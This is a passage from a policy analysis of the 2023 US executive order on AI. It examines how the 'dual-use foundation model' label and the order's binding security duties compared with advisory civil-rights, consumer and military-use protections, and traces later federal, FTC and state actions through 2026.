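| Reports from model developers and owners of large computing clusters | 2 | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| Proposed rules on foreign customers of cloud companies | 2 | None unless Commerce finished the rules |
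| Guidance, principles or plans on workers and civil rights | 7 | Advice, often about laws that already applied |
| Reports and reviews on the same subjects | 4 | Binding only on the department that had to write them |
| Meetings, coordination, funding priorities and use of existing powers | 4 | Binding only on agencies |
| Requests to "consider" something, or "encouragement" to act | 5 | Practically none |

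None of the 20 provisions required a private company to do anything. The closest one encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias. The sections on consumers and privacy follow the same pattern. For example, the health department had to set up a programme to track clinical errors involving AI, but its recommendations to hospitals would be informal.

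The security tasks were also more likely to have deadlines. Stanford HAI found deadlines on 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section, 64 percent of those on civil rights, and half of those on workers and on privacy. Its researchers had found earlier that agencies were considerably more likely to complete a task, or at least to leave public evidence of completing it, if it had a deadline.

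The civil-rights work went better than one would expect from those figures. Eight of the 20 tasks were due by the end of April 2024, and by June the Stanford researchers had found public evidence that agencies had finished six of them, some a few days late. They still listed the compulsory company reports, due in January, as "in progress", partly because Commerce hadn't disclosed which companies had to report.

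Guidance is easier to finish than a reporting system, but also easier to undo. In January 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an advisory opinion that background checks, including those on tenants, must not contain false, incomplete or outdated information. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew that opinion along with dozens of other guidance documents.

Some of the weak verbs have a legal explanation. Presidents had traditionally avoided giving direct orders to independent regulators such as the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the White House excluded them from the order's definition of "agency". In a single sentence on tenant screening, the Secretary of Housing "shall" issue guidance, while the CFPB's director "is encouraged to" do so.

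The order was much stricter about the government's own use of AI. It told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses that affect people's rights or safety, including several from the Blueprint: assessing discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and letting them appeal to a human. The budget office gave agencies until December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. A veteran whose benefits claim went through an algorithm therefore got protections that a tenant dealing with a private landlord did not. Trump's budget office replaced the guidance in April 2025 but kept impact assessments and human review for "high-impact" uses, so part of the Blueprint remained in federal policy after the order ended.

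### A tenant-screening program under both tests

A hypothetical program scores apartment applicants on 100 weighted factors, such as unpaid debts and past evictions. Its maker set the weights using the records of a million earlier tenancies.

| Condition in section 3(k) | The screening program |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | No. It learned from credit, court and tenancy records |
| Generally uses self-supervision | No. Its maker labelled each past tenancy by whether the tenant paid |
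| At least tens of billions of parameters | No. It has 100 |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | No. It scores tenants |
| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Almost certainly not. It can cost a family a home, but the definition concerns dangers to the country |

A model had to meet all five conditions, so the program would fall outside the definition even if it wrongly rejected people in every state. Training it takes about 6 × 10^10 operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each example and 100 passes through the records. The reporting threshold is more than a thousand trillion times higher. The program does qualify under the Blueprint's test, because it is an automated system that affects access to housing.

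If the company replaced its formula with a large language model from a leading laboratory, the underlying model might meet section 3(k), but only because of what it could do with pathogens or software flaws. Its developer would then report on training, security and tests for those dangers. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs", so NIST could have written guidance that brought them into the reports. But the reports would still have covered only the developer's tests of the model, and the government would not have learned from them which applicants a landlord turned away.

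The tenant still had legal protection. The Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to such programs before the order, while it was in force and after it was revoked. Tenants in Massachusetts who paid with housing vouchers sued a screening company, SafeRent, over scores that they said discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million and change its practices, and a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024.

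But under the order, Commerce was supposed to hear about a powerful model before training began, while a housing regulator typically hears about a biased program only after someone has lost an apartment, suspected the software and complained. The order gave officials no such early warning of bias, which it left to lawsuits.

### Where later documents drew the line

NIST's draft guidelines on dual-use foundation models, NIST AI 800-1, covered only deliberate misuse, so they didn't apply to a landlord who runs a biased screening program as its maker intended. NIST's companion guidance on generative AI, written under the same part of the order, doesn't have "dual-use" in its title and covers harmful bias and data privacy as well as weapons. This difference is some of the best evidence that the label affected how officials sorted harms, but it is limited because both documents were voluntary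 and NIST may have wanted to avoid writing the same advice twice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a sharper distinction in its November 2026 export-control rule on chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

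The exemption takes no protection away from consumers, though it may seem an odd way to rank dangers to parents who worry about social media's effects on their children. A licence for chips in a Malaysian data centre would do nothing for those children. The exemption looks harder to defend on security grounds. The same rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats it is meant to counter, and recommender systems affect how far disinformation spreads. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, partly because many members feared that China could manipulate the app's recommendations.

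### Targets and personal data

The critics with the strongest case accept the term "dual-use" but object that the government applied it too narrowly. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) uses it in the older sense of technology with both civilian and military uses. The paper argues that policymakers fixated on whether a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI to watch people and select targets.

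The main examples Khlaaf and colleagues give are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. They say the systems' error-prone use of personal information contributed to a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, but consider them a precedent. Companies were already offering foundation models for similar work. One contractor, Primer, advertised software that writes targeting reports from publicly available information.

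The argument also concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on enormous collections of text and images, including information about private people scraped from the internet or bought from data brokers. Data that advertisers use to find customers can also help an army locate people. On this view, commercial models connect the consumer data trade to military surveillance, and the data raises both privacy and security problems.

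Khlaaf and colleagues think the order's main tools miss this connection. Like Gupta and colleagues, they point out that a small specialised model can beat a large general one without coming near the compute threshold. Guarding model weights doesn't help much if an adversary can use the public version of a model, or recover some of its training data by asking it questions. A separate order of February 2024 restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, but it didn't cover models trained on such data. Khlaaf and colleagues would remove personal data from the training material and, if necessary, keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

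The 2023 order supports Khlaaf and colleagues' argument more than they mention. Its privacy section required the budget office to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, "other than when it is used for the purposes of national security". This excluded the purchases that worry them most from that review. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are also their subject.

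Other parts of the argument are weaker. Several of the examples involving foundation models are advertisements or proposals, which show what companies wanted to sell, not what armies used. An intelligence agency can buy someone's location from a broker and get a more reliable answer than a language model could give. Published attacks on commercial models had recovered only fragments of training text or small parts of a model, so calling the protection of weights "futile" goes too far. The focus on CBRN weapons also fits the debate of 2024 better than the policy of 2026, when the government acted against Anthropic's models over hacking.

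The government addressed military AI in a national security memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024, and an accompanying framework that prohibited some uses and required extra checks on others. But the agencies using the systems were largely responsible for policing themselves, and outsiders could see little of the result. Khlaaf and colleagues are right that the public debate about "dual-use" models mostly ignored their military uses.

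### The institute's narrower remit

When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its planned work included standards for safety, security and testing. According to the Stanford tracker, it would also give researchers places to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". "Known impacts" could easily have included biased hiring software.

That breadth didn't last. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The institute instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Lutnick renamed the institute in June, and in July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its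 general framework for managing AI risk.

Fairness work ended while security work continued, as the displacement argument would predict. But the institute's best-known work had always concerned weapons and hacking, so the change mostly ended planned work. The change also came from an administration that opposed diversity policies across the government and had already abandoned the category of "dual-use foundation model". Bias remained a federal concern, but the term took on a new meaning, as "dual-use" had earlier.

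### Does worrying about one danger crowd out another?

The best experiments on this question tested ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated outcomes including biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

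Reading about catastrophe generally made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but it didn't consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

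That is good evidence against the idea that alarming news about AI uses up the public's capacity for concern, but weaker evidence about policy. People read a few headlines once, and those headlines were about humanity's survival, whereas the "dual-use" framing was mostly about misuse. Unlike a survey respondent, an office with 20 staff has to choose what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says, in a review of the research, that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

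Fear of catastrophe may also be a poor way to mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, politicians looking for votes had good reason to keep talking about everyday harms, regardless of what officials in Washington called the models.

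Counts of laws show that security dominated AI lawmaking, which fits the displacement argument, but they don't show that "dual-use" or the order caused it. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defense authorization acts and apply to national security. But that period began nearly four years before the order. Members also attach all kinds of proposals to the defense bill because it is one of the few large bills that Congress passes every year.

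The AGORA database also typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). The Fair Housing Act doesn't mention AI, so a count of AI laws would miss the main statute protecting the tenant in the example above. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used language models to sort AGORA's documents by risk and found an emphasis on model safety. But the map is weak evidence about American consumers, because AGORA includes documents from other countries and the models misjudged at least one category.

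Foundations kept funding other work on AI despite the concern about catastrophe. In August 2023, a few months after a burst of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five. Two days after Biden signed the order, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. This is only a rough check, because these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about bioweapons.

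### Consumer protection kept moving

The FTC stayed active after October 2023, which suggests that security had not pushed consumer harms aside. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In early 2024, according to the Stanford tracker, the commission demanded information from five companies about AI investments and issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies that it accused of using AI, or claims about AI, to deceive people.

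The FTC's record since 2025 is mixed. Under Trump, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. But in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

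That inquiry involves both kinds of harm. The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices to examine how the leading laboratories handle safety, which the 2023 order had treated as a matter for the Commerce Department under a defense statute. That power doesn't depend on training compute or on whether a model is "dual-use". An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and this one may end without a case.

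Congress also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The bill needed no analogy with weapons to pass the House by 409 votes to 2, and few security proposals did better.

States went further. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about jobs, housing and loans, though legislators postponed its start after companies objected. Illinois amended its civil-rights law to cover discrimination by AI in employment. In autumn 2025, California enacted a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, two weeks later, another on companion chatbots. The legislature passed both in one session, which suggests that attention to one subject need not take attention from the other.

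### Other reasons for the gap

Consumers still got less than security did in the order itself, and some lost protections after Trump revoked it and its definition. The change of administration explains most of the losses. In January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors. In April he told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. Many complaints about biased algorithms are of this type. That December he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name.

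Existing law explains the 2023 order better than the change of president does, since that came in 2025. The White House wrote in the order that the government would "enforce existing consumer protection laws", and much of the guidance was about how old statutes applied to new software. No comparable statute required a developer to tell anyone that its model could help make a pathogen, so it made sense to create a new duty there rather than only issue guidance.

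The President's legal powers may also explain the gap between the two kinds of provision. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information for national defense, but he had no equivalent power to make every landlord or employer test software for bias. On this account, the gap would have existed even if the order had called its models "advanced" instead of "dual-use".

But Biden could have gone further and required contractors to test hiring software for discrimination as a condition of their contracts. Presidents had used federal contracts to regulate companies for decades, most famously through the 1965 order that Trump later revoked. Biden's order instead gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for contractors. It isn't clear from the public record whether that reflected legal caution, opposition from business or a lower priority.

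The remaining explanation is that the order deliberately divided the work, with Commerce watching the most powerful models while housing, labour and consumer agencies dealt with uses in their own fields. The order's structure fits this explanation well. The arrangement has advantages, since a housing official knows far more about evictions than an export-control officer does. But it works only if each agency has the staff and the will to do its share, and an agency can lose both after an election.

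Military use fits the division least well. A tenant wrongly rejected by a program can go to a housing agency or a court, but someone abroad wrongly marked as a target by a military system has no consumer agency to complain to and little chance of learning which model was involved. The 2023 order left such cases to the national-security memorandum, and so to the government that uses the system.
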